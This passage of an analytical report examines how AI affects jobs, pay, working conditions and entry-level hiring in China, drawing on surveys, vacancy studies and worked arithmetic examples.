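The most common counterargument concerns responsibility. Guo Xunhua, a professor at Tsinghua University, compares people who work with agents to guardians, as Chen Weicheng (陈维城, 2026) reported in the *Beijing News*. Guo argues that an agent can decide and learn but can't bear responsibility, so a person must set its goals, guide it and answer for the results. This is a good reason to keep a responsible person, but it doesn't require that person to do much of the work. A factory director answers for thousands of parts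 they have never seen. One person could likewise answer for a hundred agents if the sampling and alarms are good enough to make the responsibility more than a formality.

Others argue that people will remain better at combining the parts of a business. In the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace*, Ian Lee of the Adecco Group compares this work to conducting an orchestra, because agents may perform single tasks well but someone has to see how the tasks fit together and when to intervene. He has seen companies bring experienced workers back to guide work done with AI. Adecco is a staffing company and benefits if firms keep needing people, but his observation is specific enough to take seriously. Current systems probably do lack context. It is much less certain that they always will, since several agents at ZTE's warehouse already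 coordinate decisions that planners might once have made.

In a survey by Tencent and Fudan University, 79 percent of the tracked respondents who used AI at work said it let them spend more time on judgement or creative work, according to a commentary by the sociologist Zhuang Jiachi (庄家炽, 2026). If AI drafts the standard letters, for example, an employee can spend longer on the difficult ones. But these answers don't show whether the extra judgement improved anything, and people may tend to describe whatever work they have left as needing judgement.

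The human share of the work will probably fall fastest where cases are similar, mistakes do little harm and results are easy to measure. People are likely to stay involved longer where someone has to decide what the company wants or where customers and employees insist on dealing with a person. That preference can persist even once AI is as accurate as people. Total human work doesn't have to fall, though, if the number of cases grows enough. An office that cuts staff time per case from 10 minutes to 3.5 would need almost three times as many cases to keep total staff hours the same.

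## Whether AI replaces jobs or adds to them

The number of people a company needs depends on how much work comes in, how fast it gets done with AI, and which tasks AI takes over. AI substitutes for workers when it does a task in their place, and complements them when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable.

Suppose a translator spends six hours a day on drafts and two hours interpreting at business negotiations. If AI writes the drafts, it substitutes for the translator in that task. If the translator can then attend four times as many negotiations, and clients pay for them, AI complements the interpreting. Li Qiang, a vice-president of Zhaopin, described a similar change in Sangdan and Tang's article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*. Li said demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 and began to recover by 2026, but companies now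 want people who can also negotiate and receive clients.

A job consists of several tasks, so AI can replace a worker in some and complement the same worker in others. *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), from ShanghaiTech University, compares telephone customer service with Java programming. Language models can do much of the work in both, but programmers still have to design systems and deal with faults in live software, while telephone agents have little left to do.

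Job titles are a poor guide to the tasks a job involves. Chen, Fang and colleagues analysed 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) and scored each task from 0 to 1 by how far a language model could take it over. The average score for "production worker" was about 0.17 in the lowest-paid advertisements and 0.48 in the highest-paid, which described quality records and coordination more than assembly.

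### Can Ernst's claim be tested?

Ernst told Chen Xiyu that the effect on jobs depends mainly on whether a person's work complements AI. In his view, those whose work does will keep their jobs, which will become better and more productive. Others risk losing their jobs or seeing their working conditions clearly worsen.

To test this claim, researchers have to score how well each job complements AI from its tasks, before looking at who kept their job. They can then compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in complementarity. If both kinds shrink at the same rate, the claim is wrong. If researchers instead counted employees as complements to AI only because they stayed, no result could contradict Ernst.

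Researchers at ShanghaiTech University came fairly close to such a test. They scored 65,200 tasks and job requirements for exposure to AI and for complementarity, meaning how much the work relies on physical presence, judgement and responsibility. Of about 40 million vacancies from January to April 2026, 33.2 percent were highly exposed, and 26.6 percent were highly exposed with low complementarity. Four in five of the highly exposed vacancies were in this second group, which Ernst would expect to do badly. The researchers report that hiring fell significantly only where high exposure came with low complementarity. Demand grew for highly exposed jobs paying more than 12,000 yuan a month.

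That supports Ernst, but the researchers used GPT-5.5 to score tasks after most of the hiring changes had happened. The model may have learned from its training data which jobs were shrinking. A stricter test would freeze the scores now and compare them with hiring in 2028.

Complementarity is also hard to score. Chen and colleagues, who seem to have used the same database, had 14 AI models score a common set of tasks. Their scores agreed least on complementarity, with a reliability of 0.57 compared with 0.81 for exposure. Handling customer complaints scored high on both exposure and complementarity, but ShanghaiTech rates telephone customer service very low on complementarity. An insurer's service staff could therefore appear safe or at risk of replacement, depending on how many of their calls are complaints.

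Ernst's claim also leaves out work that AI barely affects. In ShanghaiTech's data, the best predictors of growth in an occupation's share of hiring were hands-on skill (a correlation of 0.55) and the need to be on site (0.53). The jobs of nurses and security guards may be safe because AI can't do them, whether or not AI makes these workers more productive.

### The insurer's 300 staff

When AI makes employees more productive, a company may need fewer of them. The insurer in the ILO study went from handling 20 items per employee a day to 50. The number of staff it needs is the daily volume divided by the number of items each person handles.

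| Items a day | Staff needed at 20 items each | Staff needed at 50 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 300 | 120 |
| 9,000 | 450 | 180 |
| 15,000 | 750 | 300 |
| 18,000 | 900 | 360 |

At the old volume of 6,000 items, the insurer would need 120 people and could cut 180 jobs. At the reported volume of 15,000, it needs all 300, and any further growth would require hiring. In general, if AI multiplies output per person by *g* and the volume of work is multiplied by *d*, the number of staff needed is multiplied by *d*/*g*, so staff numbers grow only if *d* is larger than *g*.

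The insurer might never have handled 15,000 items at the old cost, so it would be misleading to say that AI replaced 450 people just because that many items would once have needed 750.

Lower prices are one reason why volume might grow. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, measures how strongly customers respond to a price change. If labour is a company's only cost, and the company passes its whole saving on to customers, then the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level. With constant elasticity, sales rise by a factor of *g*^*ε*, so the number of staff changes by a factor of

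*g*^(*ε* − 1).

For *g* = 2.5, a company with 300 staff would need about 190 if *ε* were 0.5, still 300 if it were 1, and about 474 if it were 1.5.

Policyholders don't usually pay per question, so an insurer can't expect much growth from answering questions more cheaply. The number of questions will probably level off once the insurer has cleared any backlog and customers are used to faster replies. The education technology company that halved its price is more likely to need more staff, because some parents who couldn't afford the old price may now sign up. But its costs fell by 80 percent, so it may need several times as many pupils before it hires anyone.

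### Job cuts without layoffs

If the insurer's volume had stayed at 6,000 items, it could have reduced its staff without dismissing anyone. If 30 percent of the staff left each year and the insurer stopped replacing them, it would have 210 people after one year, 147 after two, and 120 after a little over two and a half. There would be no layoffs, although 180 jobs had gone. Much of the loss would fall on job seekers, many of them young, because the insurer used to hire 90 people a year to stay the same size.

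Chinese companies have reasons to prefer gradual job cuts to mass layoffs. They need government approval to cut more than 10 percent of their workforce, and courts have ruled against some that replaced workers with AI. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and attrition instead of one mass layoff, according to *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Manila Times in June. In November, the Russian news agency Prime summarised a Bloomberg report that quiet cuts at leading technology companies had affected up to 30 percent of staff in some departments. The average cut was presumably much smaller, since 30 percent is the top of the range.

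Other cuts are sudden. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, told the Associated Press that his boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026). The timing suggests that AI played a part, though it doesn't show that AI now does their work.

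The clearest case of substitution is in micro-dramas, which are very short series made for phones. AI can generate the actors and the sets, so a studio needs few people for filming. A producer who lost her job in February told Reuters that her production department had employed 30 to 40 people. After the switch to AI, each group shrank to about 10, with only two people left on live-action filming. The number of live-action series fell by about 75 percent in a year, according to Chinese media reports cited by ABC News.

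### What happened at listed companies

Before generative AI, Chinese companies that adopted AI tended to add employees. Peng Shuhong (彭树宏, 2024), in 《人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳》 ("Artificial intelligence application and enterprise employment"), counted AI-related terms in the annual reports of listed companies from 2007 to 2021. A company that used 10 percent more of these terms had about 0.66 percent more employees, after allowing for its finances, industry, city and other lasting characteristics. The result held when Peng used a government "smart cities" programme to predict which companies would adopt AI.

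Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of an industry's companies using AI was associated with about 2.8 percent fewer employees at companies without it. If adopters hire 50 people while their rivals lose 60, a study of adopters alone will suggest that AI creates jobs even though the industry has lost 10. But the finding about rivals is weaker than the one about adopters because Peng's calculation doesn't account for lasting differences between industries. Industries that use a lot of AI may simply have smaller companies.

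Peng also tested whether demand matters in the way the elasticity formula predicts. AI was associated with more jobs in manufacturing, where customers respond strongly to prices, but not at electricity, gas and water companies, whose customers respond less. The estimate for the utilities comes from only 573 observations and is so imprecise that the true effect could be the same as in manufacturing. The theory is sound, but this comparison adds little support to it.

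Cheng (2025), in *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment*, studied listed companies from 2016 to 2023 and found that total hiring fell modestly as they became more digital. These companies recruited more managers, professionals and technicians, and fewer manual and support staff. This doesn't necessarily contradict Peng, since "digital" covers much more than AI, and a company can hire fewer people and still grow if fewer leave.

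Chen and colleagues report that since late 2023, the work in Chinese job advertisements has shifted towards hands-on and on-site tasks and away from tasks that language models can do. Earlier digital tools seem to have put pressure on manual jobs, while generative AI puts pressure on people who write, design or answer questions. Studies that end before 2023 are therefore a poor guide to who is at risk now.

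### Vacancies since 2023

Hiring demand fell 29 percent for editors, 23 percent for customer service staff and 21 percent for visual designers between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Zhaopin figures reported by Sangdan and Tang. Demand rose 73 percent for jobs requiring skills with large language models and 81 percent for AI product managers. These percentages can mislead because the groups differ in size. If a platform had 100,000 vacancies for customer service staff and 5,000 for AI product managers, these changes would remove 23,000 vacancies and add about 4,000.

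ShanghaiTech estimated AI's share of the change by comparing highly exposed occupations with on-site jobs that AI hardly affects, starting from the last four months of 2023. Hiring in the exposed occupations fell behind by 2.6 percent in 2024, 30.1 percent in 2025 and 16.9 percent in early 2026. The researchers think companies panicked in 2025, cut more than AI could replace, and then resumed some hiring. According to Prime's summary, Bloomberg's report cites a study of nearly 10 million vacancies in which hiring fell about 10 percentage points more for exposed jobs than for less exposed ones.

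These gaps could partly reflect changes in who advertises online. If recruitment sites sign up more delivery companies, advertisements for drivers increase and office jobs appear to fall behind, even if no office job has disappeared. Chen and colleagues say that part of the growth in their data comes from wider platform coverage, which they can't fully separate from real growth.

Tasks are disappearing more slowly than jobs. In Chen and colleagues' data, the more exposed an occupation was to AI, the more its share of advertisements fell, with a slope of −1.33. The slope for tasks was −0.83. A company may, for example, stop advertising for a copywriter and ask its product managers to write the first drafts. ShanghaiTech's team counts about 21 million vacancies created by recombining tasks in this way, or 18.6 percent of recruitment, according to Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market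 but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition*. The number of jobs still falls if a merged job replaces two older ones.

All this can happen without a visible rise in unemployment, which Ernst said had not increased markedly. ShanghaiTech puts the total shortfall in exposed hiring since 2023 at about 13.6 million advertisements. Even if each stood for one lost job, that would be less than 2 percent of China's roughly 734 million workers, and many of those affected would have found other work. China's unemployment survey counts anyone who works for even an hour in the survey week as employed, so a designer who now delivers meals isn't counted as unemployed. Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*, argued that a surge in such "flexible employment" was hiding deeper weakness.

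Reuters cites Citibank's estimate that 9.6 percent of Chinese jobs, or about 70 million workers, are at high risk of displacement by AI. Bloomberg Economics arrived at roughly the same number. Both figures are forecasts and don't measure how many jobs have already been lost.

### AI or the slowdown?

China's labour market has been weak since its property market began to shrink about five years ago, so companies would have cut some jobs even without AI. Ernst told Yang that young people's difficulties were mostly due to the slowdown. Workers who spoke to Sangdan and Tang also said AI wasn't the only reason for layoffs.

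The effects of AI and weak sales on jobs are hard to separate because each changes the effect of the other. Suppose a company's sales fall by 10 percent while AI makes its staff 25 percent more productive. It then needs 0.9/1.25 = 72 percent of its former staff. The fall in sales alone would have cut 10 percent of jobs, and AI alone 20 percent. But if sales had grown by 25 percent, the company could have adopted the same AI without cutting any jobs. Managers at a company with falling sales could therefore attribute the same cuts to either AI or weak sales.

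Wu Qiong (a pseudonym), a data analyst whom Sangdan and Tang interviewed, lost her job in April after using AI to automate her own reports. She might have lost it even if she had kept writing them by hand, because her employer, which had moved into AI a year earlier, was struggling with rising computing costs and fixed client budgets. The company dismissed her whole department of 50 and, by her estimate, more than 60 percent of its staff overall.

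Timing can roughly separate the causes. A Peking University and Zhaopin report found that the jobs most exposed to language models had the largest falls in advertisements between 2022 and 2024, according to China Daily. But the market research firm IDC found that only 9.6 percent of Chinese industrial enterprises said they used AI models and agents in 2024, and ShanghaiTech's gap for that year was tiny. So much of the early fall probably had causes other than AI. Sales jobs, for example, are exposed to AI but also decline when customers stop buying.

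The case that AI is responsible is stronger from 2025, when IDC's adoption figure jumped to 47.5 percent and ShanghaiTech's gap between exposed and other jobs widened sharply. The slowdown had begun years earlier, so it doesn't easily explain that sudden change. Chen and colleagues still warn that their results fit a business-cycle explanation as well as a technological one. AI probably explains a good part of the recent fall in hiring for editors, designers and customer service staff, but much less of the general shortage of jobs.

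The causes may also reinforce each other. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of the Chinese debate, reports that many economists fear a vicious circle in which weak demand pushes companies to cut costs with AI, people who lose jobs or income spend less, and demand weakens further. The insurer's arithmetic makes this plausible, since a productivity gain eliminates the most jobs when sales aren't growing. Companies could also break the circle by passing productivity gains on through lower prices or higher wages.

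### Pay

An employee whose work complements AI may still not earn more, because AI can help beginners so much that experience becomes less scarce. When Xia Xue's company switched to AI-generated micro-dramas, she had already learned AI video editing, a skill that complemented AI but was easy for others to learn. The company laid her off anyway. Sangdan and Tang write that the company could hire cheaper, less experienced people because the work now required less technical skill.

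Lower fees can also offset the gain from working faster. An illustrator who works twice as fast at half the fee earns the same per hour, and needs twice as many commissions to earn the same per month. Zhu Zijian, another of Caixin's interviewees, found that clients responded to his faster work by demanding lower fees and shorter deadlines, and his income fell. Li Meng, a visual designer, found employers combining design, video editing, social media and AI image generation in one job. Monthly pay had dropped from about 10,000 yuan to between 5,000 and 8,000. A part-time translator in Chengdu told the Associated Press that pay in his industry was less than half what it had been years earlier.

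These are individual accounts from badly affected occupations. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) looked at wages more broadly, combining 1.6 million job advertisements with a national household survey. It found that 1,000 more AI-related advertisements in a city raised wages there by about 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Women gained 0.5 to 0.7 percent, while men had no measurable gain. But the household data end in 2022, before most companies had generative AI, and advertisements for AI specialists don't measure how much other workers' jobs involve AI. The study gives little reason to expect translators' pay to recover.

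Ernst's concern about wages is "algorithmic collusion", which doesn't require AI to replace anyone. Suppose all the restaurants in a district use software that recommends what to pay. If waiters won't leave when every restaurant offers 24 yuan an hour instead of 26, the software can learn to recommend 24 to all of them. The owners haven't agreed to this with each other, but the waiters can no longer get a better offer next door. Detecting this would require data on the recommendations as well as on wages, because pay also falls when many people are looking for work. The danger is plausible, but Ernst's warning is not evidence that algorithms have already lowered Chinese wages.

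### Working conditions and workers' fears

*Workplace AI in China* (Sun, 2024), a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that AI had made Chinese workplaces more efficient without making jobs better. Sun conducted more than 50 interviews in Shenzhen and Beijing in early 2023, mainly about tools that employers use to recruit, manage and evaluate staff. Workers described heavier workloads and more stress, because they had to satisfy both a human supervisor and the software's targets. Employers controlled the data and algorithms, which weakened workers' bargaining position.

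Sun found her interviewees through her own contacts and their referrals, so the paper can't show how common these problems were. It also predates most use of generative AI at work, but newer accounts describe similar pressure. Reuters found that some employers now measure how many tokens their staff use, as a sign of efficiency. Li Meng said that projects that used to take 10 days were now due in five.

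Replacing people too early can also make work harder for those who stay. Yang Ru, who works for a music distributor, told Sangdan and Tang that streaming platforms had dismissed the contractors who sorted songs, believing AI could do it. The work went to the remaining employees, who now took half a day to answer questions they used to answer in five minutes.

Some workers have better experiences, such as those in the Tencent and Fudan University survey who said AI gave them more time for judgement or creative work. But a job can become more interesting while its workload also increases.

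Fear of replacement has spread faster than measured job losses. Bloomberg's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* (2026) quoted Citi's economists, who wrote in April 2026 that the effect on the labour market had "so far been largely in sentiment". By June, posts tagged "AI anxiety" had more than 7.8 million views on the social media app RedNote, though views don't measure how many people are worried. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, told the Associated Press that there seemed to be far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, and that people who feared being replaced were often eager to try starting a business with AI.

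Fear of losing work to AI can affect people who keep their jobs. An employee who expects AI to take over their work is less likely to ask for a raise or refuse an extra task, so pay and conditions could worsen even where AI can't yet do the job.

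## Skills and the first jobs of young workers

Whether AI complements someone's work depends partly on their skills. A junior bookkeeper who uses AI to prepare a client's tax return has to know how to operate the tool, including which documents to give it. She also has to know the field, such as how the tax rules treat a leased car. Finally, she needs the judgement to check the result, which means noticing that a total looks too low for a business of that size and knowing which invoice to open first.

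People can learn to operate an AI tool in days or weeks, and this gets easier as the tools improve. Knowledge of a field takes years of study and work. Judgement comes mostly from doing the work, making mistakes and having someone more experienced point them out, so it is hard to teach in a course.

Field knowledge can make up for a lack of technical skill. Wang Guoyin did not know how to program, but his knowledge of sick cattle enabled him to build Mengniu's cattle diagnosis tool. The World Economic Forum article describes a similar case in finance, where business staff built an AI workflow themselves because they understood the process better than a separate technical team did.

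Skill with the tools can also hide a lack of knowledge or judgement. Huang Xiao (a pseudonym), a civil servant, told Sangdan and Tang about a colleague who used to struggle at work but, after turning to AI, was soon writing five or six good reports a day. A reader couldn't tell from the reports alone whether the colleague could have found a mistake in them.

### When AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts

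At the recruitment firm in the ILO study, junior consultants now do more senior work. This is an example of skill levelling, in which AI helps beginners more than experts and so narrows the gap between their results.

In the ILO's review of generative AI and work organisation, Merola and colleagues conclude that AI tends to narrow gaps in simple tasks but can widen them in complex work that needs judgement. The invented figures below show how both can happen. In each case the beginner accepts every answer the AI gives, while the expert corrects most of its mistakes.

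| Cases handled correctly | Routine work | Complex work |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85% | 40% |
| Beginner without AI | 60% | 50% |
| Beginner with AI | 85% | 40% |
| Expert without AI | 90% | 80% |
| Expert with AI | 95% | 85% |
| Gap without AI | 30 points | 30 points |
| Gap with AI | 10 points | 45 points |

The beginner behaves the same way in both columns, so whether that behaviour helps depends only on the AI's accuracy. As AI improves, more work will resemble the routine column, and levelling should become more common.

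The experiments in the review give mixed results on who gains most from AI. In a large trial at several companies, less experienced software developers gained more from coding assistants than their senior colleagues. AI advice helped strong entrepreneurs but could leave weak ones worse off, because the two groups differed in how they turned general suggestions into decisions. A 2026 study of code on the sharing site GitHub found gains averaging 2 to 4 percent, mostly among experienced developers, and no significant benefit for those early in their careers.

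The recruitment firm probably does both types of work. Sorting CVs is fairly routine, but judging whether a finance director would suit a client abroad is not. Chen Xiyu doesn't report who checks the junior consultants' work or how long their placements last, so it is unclear how much of the gap AI has closed.

### Skills that people stop using

People who hand a task to AI may get worse at doing it themselves. Researchers could test this by giving AI to a random half of a company's staff for a year, then measuring how well everyone does the work without it. Merola and colleagues cite no such trial.

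The closest evidence in the review comes from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced developers produced more and better work when they lost access. This suggests that they had been using AI in ways that held them back, but it isn't evidence that they had lost skills, because in that case their work should have got worse without AI. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, and much worse at programming than current systems.

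The greater danger for beginners may be that they never learn the skill. According to the World Economic Forum article, strong AI-assisted work can hide whether an employee could explain or challenge it. A manager could find out by asking the employee to defend a piece of work without the AI.

### Why first jobs are at risk

Companies usually give beginners tasks such as entering data, doing basic accounts and answering standard questions. AI can easily take over these tasks because they are short, mostly written and fairly easy to check. But beginners also learn from them how clients behave and how colleagues correct mistakes. A company that gives the tasks to AI saves money immediately and runs short of experienced staff only years later. It may expect to hire experienced people from elsewhere, but this will fail if every other company has made the same choice.

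Suppose a trainee costs an employer 120,000 yuan a year, including a supervisor's time, and does routine work worth 110,000. The net cost of training is 10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for 20,000, the trainee's work is worth only 20,000, and the net cost rises to 100,000 a year. Suppose also that a fully trained employee eventually earns employers 400,000 yuan more than they cost, but half of all trainees leave for a competitor as soon as they finish. The employer that trained them can then expect an average gain of 200,000 per trainee.

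| Per trainee | Before AI | With AI | With AI and faster learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of training | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Net cost of training | 30,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Employer's expected gain | 200,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| Gain to all employers | 400,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan |

In the middle case, training costs an employer more than it can expect to get back but less than employers as a group would gain. Each company therefore saves money by not training anyone, even though employers as a group lose 100,000 yuan for every trainee they don't take on.

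The last column shows the main reply to this worry. If beginners can ask AI questions and see good examples of finished work, they might learn in one year what used to take three, and training them would pay again. The customer support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond partly supports this, since the AI assistant passed on what the company's best agents did. But faster work doesn't prove faster learning, and a beginner who only copies the AI's suggestions may learn very little.

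Trainees could also accept lower pay in return for training. In the example, a pay cut of 40,000 yuan a year would bring the cost below the employer's expected gain, though many graduates in Beijing or Shanghai couldn't afford it. AI may soon do much of the expert work too. Companies would then need fewer trained people and would be right to train fewer, but this would hardly help young workers.

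### Ernst's view of today's entrants

Ernst told Chen Xiyu that young people face a structural challenge because AI easily takes over entry-level tasks and because the people now entering the labour market were educated before generative AI.

The point about education needs qualifying, because a student who finished a four-year degree in summer 2026 started only about two months before ChatGPT's release and so could have used generative AI for much of the degree. The claim fits better as a criticism of what universities taught. According to ShanghaiTech's announcement, published by Yicai, the relative popularity of degree subjects with high and low exposure to AI hardly changed between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between a subject's popularity with applicants and employers' demand four years later was only 0.23.

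Outdated education should matter less with each new group of graduates, as universities change their courses and students grow up with the technology. But the loss of entry-level tasks could get worse as AI improves, and better-educated graduates would face it too.

In December 2025, Ernst told Yicai Global that AI was making it harder for young software engineers to find work, but that such cases were relatively minor. By September 2026, he was warning about the risks to young people in general as more companies adopt AI.

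### Evidence from Chinese job advertisements

The most detailed Chinese evidence comes from researchers at ShanghaiTech University, who measured how strongly exposure to AI was associated with falling demand for different groups of workers. In their results, a more negative slope means that hiring fell more as exposure rose.

| Type of job | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years' experience | −0.25 |
| 5 to 10 years' experience | −0.05 |
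| Monthly pay of 5,000 to 8,000 yuan | −0.31 |
| Associate degree or below | −0.23 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.16 |
| Master's degree | −0.11 |

The link was five times as strong for people near the start of their careers as for those with five to ten years of experience. Because the slopes compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, a slowdown in junior hiring could produce this pattern if it hit office jobs harder than jobs in shops and hospitals, but not if it hit every occupation equally.

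The researchers call the result an "entrance trap", in which employers stop offering the low-paid jobs where newcomers used to learn. Jobs for people with little experience still make up 92.2 percent of roles in the median occupation, but employers increasingly expect new graduates to handle complex tasks from the start. The published slopes leave out people with no experience, the group most relevant to first jobs, since someone with one to three years' experience has already had one.

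Zhang and Li (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, report that the mismatch between workers' education and their jobs has worsened in China overall but eased in occupations highly exposed to AI. This could be good news for graduates who had been overqualified for their work. It could also mean that employers have raised their requirements, so the graduates they hire fit the job better but others are no longer hired.

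Zhang Dandan, the Peking University economist who co-wrote that article, thinks companies are mostly protecting the staff they have. She said in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that they would rather freeze or reduce outside hiring than dismiss people, and that many of those who lose jobs find new ones quickly. If she is right, the harm would fall mostly on people looking for a first job, as in the insurer example.

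None of these Chinese sources follows the same young people over time. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), also at Peking University, reviewed the research on AI and inequality and wrote that the effect of company reorganisation on young workers and junior posts still needs study.

### The demand for AI skills

Graduates who can work with AI are in a better position. The recruitment platform Maimai reported that nearly four in ten job advertisements for new graduates were AI-related in the first five months of 2026, up from nearly three in ten a year earlier (Ma, 2026, *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China*). In Beijing the share was half.

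The AI-related share of graduate vacancies can rise without any increase in AI jobs. If employers post 1,000 graduate vacancies one year and 750 the next, and 300 are AI-related in both years, the share rises from 30 to 40 percent. A fall in total graduate vacancies may explain part of the change. In Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026), a careers adviser at a leading university said that graduate hiring and average salaries were both lower in spring 2026 than in 2024 and 2025. But the number of AI vacancies has also grown. On the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin, average monthly AI job postings rose by 74.1 percent in 2025.

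Another Maimai report, cited in Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026), put AI roles at 26.2 percent of vacancies at "new economy" companies in January and February 2026, up from 2.3 percent a year earlier. This elevenfold rise is hard to reconcile with the much slower rise in graduate advertisements on the same platform. Differing definitions may again be the reason. Maimai may count a job as an AI role only if it involves building AI, while a graduate advertisement may count as AI-related if the job only involves using it.

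Employers also want more from beginners than skill with AI. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* found that employers were seven times as likely to ask for traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and strategic thinking, in junior roles highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Before their first job, graduates can learn to use a chatbot much more easily than they can gain experience of leading people.

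### Studies of young workers elsewhere

American data come closer to showing what happens inside companies. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online CVs to track junior and senior staff at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025.

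Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar trends from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than expected from the comparison with other firms. Senior employment showed no similar break in trend. The fall came mainly from slower hiring, as junior staff at adopters became slightly less likely to leave. This closely matches Zhang Dandan's account of China.

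The study also suggests that companies that use AI to give beginners harder work, as the recruitment firm successfully did with its junior consultants, may be unusual, at least in the United States. In adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, tasks that AI can do became less common, but senior tasks did not become measurably more common. Promotions increased slightly, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost hiring.

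The fall began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. If those expectations were too high, some of the jobs could come back. But AI systems are far more capable now, so the expectations may turn out to have been mostly right, though early.

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found that US vacancies for junior software developers fell 14 to 15 percent relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release. Mechanical engineering showed no such fall. Employers mostly asked for more experience under the same job titles, so some "junior" jobs were no longer suitable for beginners.

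Meng and Chen (2026) present the most serious challenge to blaming AI in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They compared US employment in 2021–22 with the end of 2025. Among people aged 22 to 24, employment fell by about 13 percent in the industries most exposed to AI and rose by about 9 percent in the others. After subtracting the same difference between industries for people aged 35 to 44, they found a relative fall of about 16 percent.

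Meng and Chen then applied the same calculation to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI, and found relative falls of about 15 and 18 percent. Young people in these industries apparently suffer whenever companies become cautious about hiring. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs after the earlier recessions, but this time their employment held steady or rose slightly. This difference is consistent with AI replacing junior tasks, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it is.

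The main alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring in the United States is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which hit technology companies hard. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this and found no sign that junior employment was more sensitive to interest rates at firms that adopted AI than at other firms. Their result is the best evidence that AI itself reduced junior hiring, although early adopters may have differed from other firms in ways the data don't capture.

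European results are mixed. Merola and colleagues cite a study in which British firms with high exposure to AI cut junior positions, though its data came from LinkedIn, which over-represents professionals. Meng and Chen report that researchers with records for the whole Danish labour market found no decline among early-career workers that they could link to AI adoption. Meng and Chen also cite a US study in which companies that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

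### Other reasons why young Chinese people struggle

China's unemployment rate for non-students aged 16 to 24 was 15.6 percent in May 2026, up from 14.9 percent a year earlier, according to Ma. Among people aged 25 to 29, the rate reached 7.7 percent in March, up from 7.2 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Unemployment Engulfs Key Chinese Age Group as AI Use Spreads* (2026) attributed that rise to seasonal pressures and the effects of the war in Iran, and named AI as a growing risk.

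A record 12.7 million graduates were also due to enter a weak job market in 2026, according to *As millions graduate, China urges SOEs, internet firms to offer more jobs* (Nurmamat, 2026), so they would have more trouble finding work even if no company used AI. Ernst told Yang that China's youth unemployment was not exceptionally high, since some European countries had rates above 20 percent.

Unemployment rates by age can't separate the effects of AI from those of a general slowdown. Rates by degree subject would be more useful, because a slowdown should hurt most graduates, while AI should do more harm to those who trained for jobs exposed to AI. The best guess for now, as for hiring in general, is that AI matters a good deal in the most exposed jobs but much less elsewhere.

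### Who gets training at work

Companies could replace some of the learning that beginners used to get from routine tasks. The World Economic Forum article advises them to work out what beginners learn from a task before giving it to AI. An accounting firm might, for example, let trainees prepare one return in ten by hand and compare it with the AI's version. This would take some time but give them practice at finding errors.

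Large firms are more likely to offer training. The ILO's study of Kuwait's private sector reportedly found training programmes at 65 percent of large firms and 29 percent of smaller ones. Cost is one likely reason. A course that costs 50,000 yuan to develop comes to 50 yuan per person for a firm with 1,000 employees and 2,500 yuan for one with 20. A small firm also finds it harder to spare an employee for a day.

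The evidence for China has no comparable split by company size, but it suggests that employers ask for AI skills more readily than they teach them. Nearly half of the professionals in a 2025 Zhaopin report said their employers had explicitly required them to improve their AI skills over the previous year, according to Sangdan and Tang. But China Daily reported that only 18 percent of Chinese frontline staff had clear guidance on using AI. That figure covers guidance rather than training, but a company that hasn't told staff what to use AI for is unlikely to be teaching them to use it well.

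Lack of time to learn may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Participants at a September seminar in Shanghai broadly agreed that the real bottlenecks included whether organisations would give employees time to learn, Guo Jinhui (郭晋晖, 2026) reported for Yicai. Bettina Schaller of the Adecco Group said most workers had no time to teach themselves AI and their employers weren't offering them opportunities to learn it. She argued that people should learn it through their actual tasks and that employers should take responsibility for this.

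Shweta Ratanpura, a graphic designer who won a bronze medal at the 2019 WorldSkills competition, told the seminar that AI now takes minutes to do design work that used to take between an hour and a week. She took a master's degree in human-computer interaction and now designs user interfaces. Few designers can afford to return to university, and those who never got a first job have no employer to train them.

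## Protecting workers when AI is introduced

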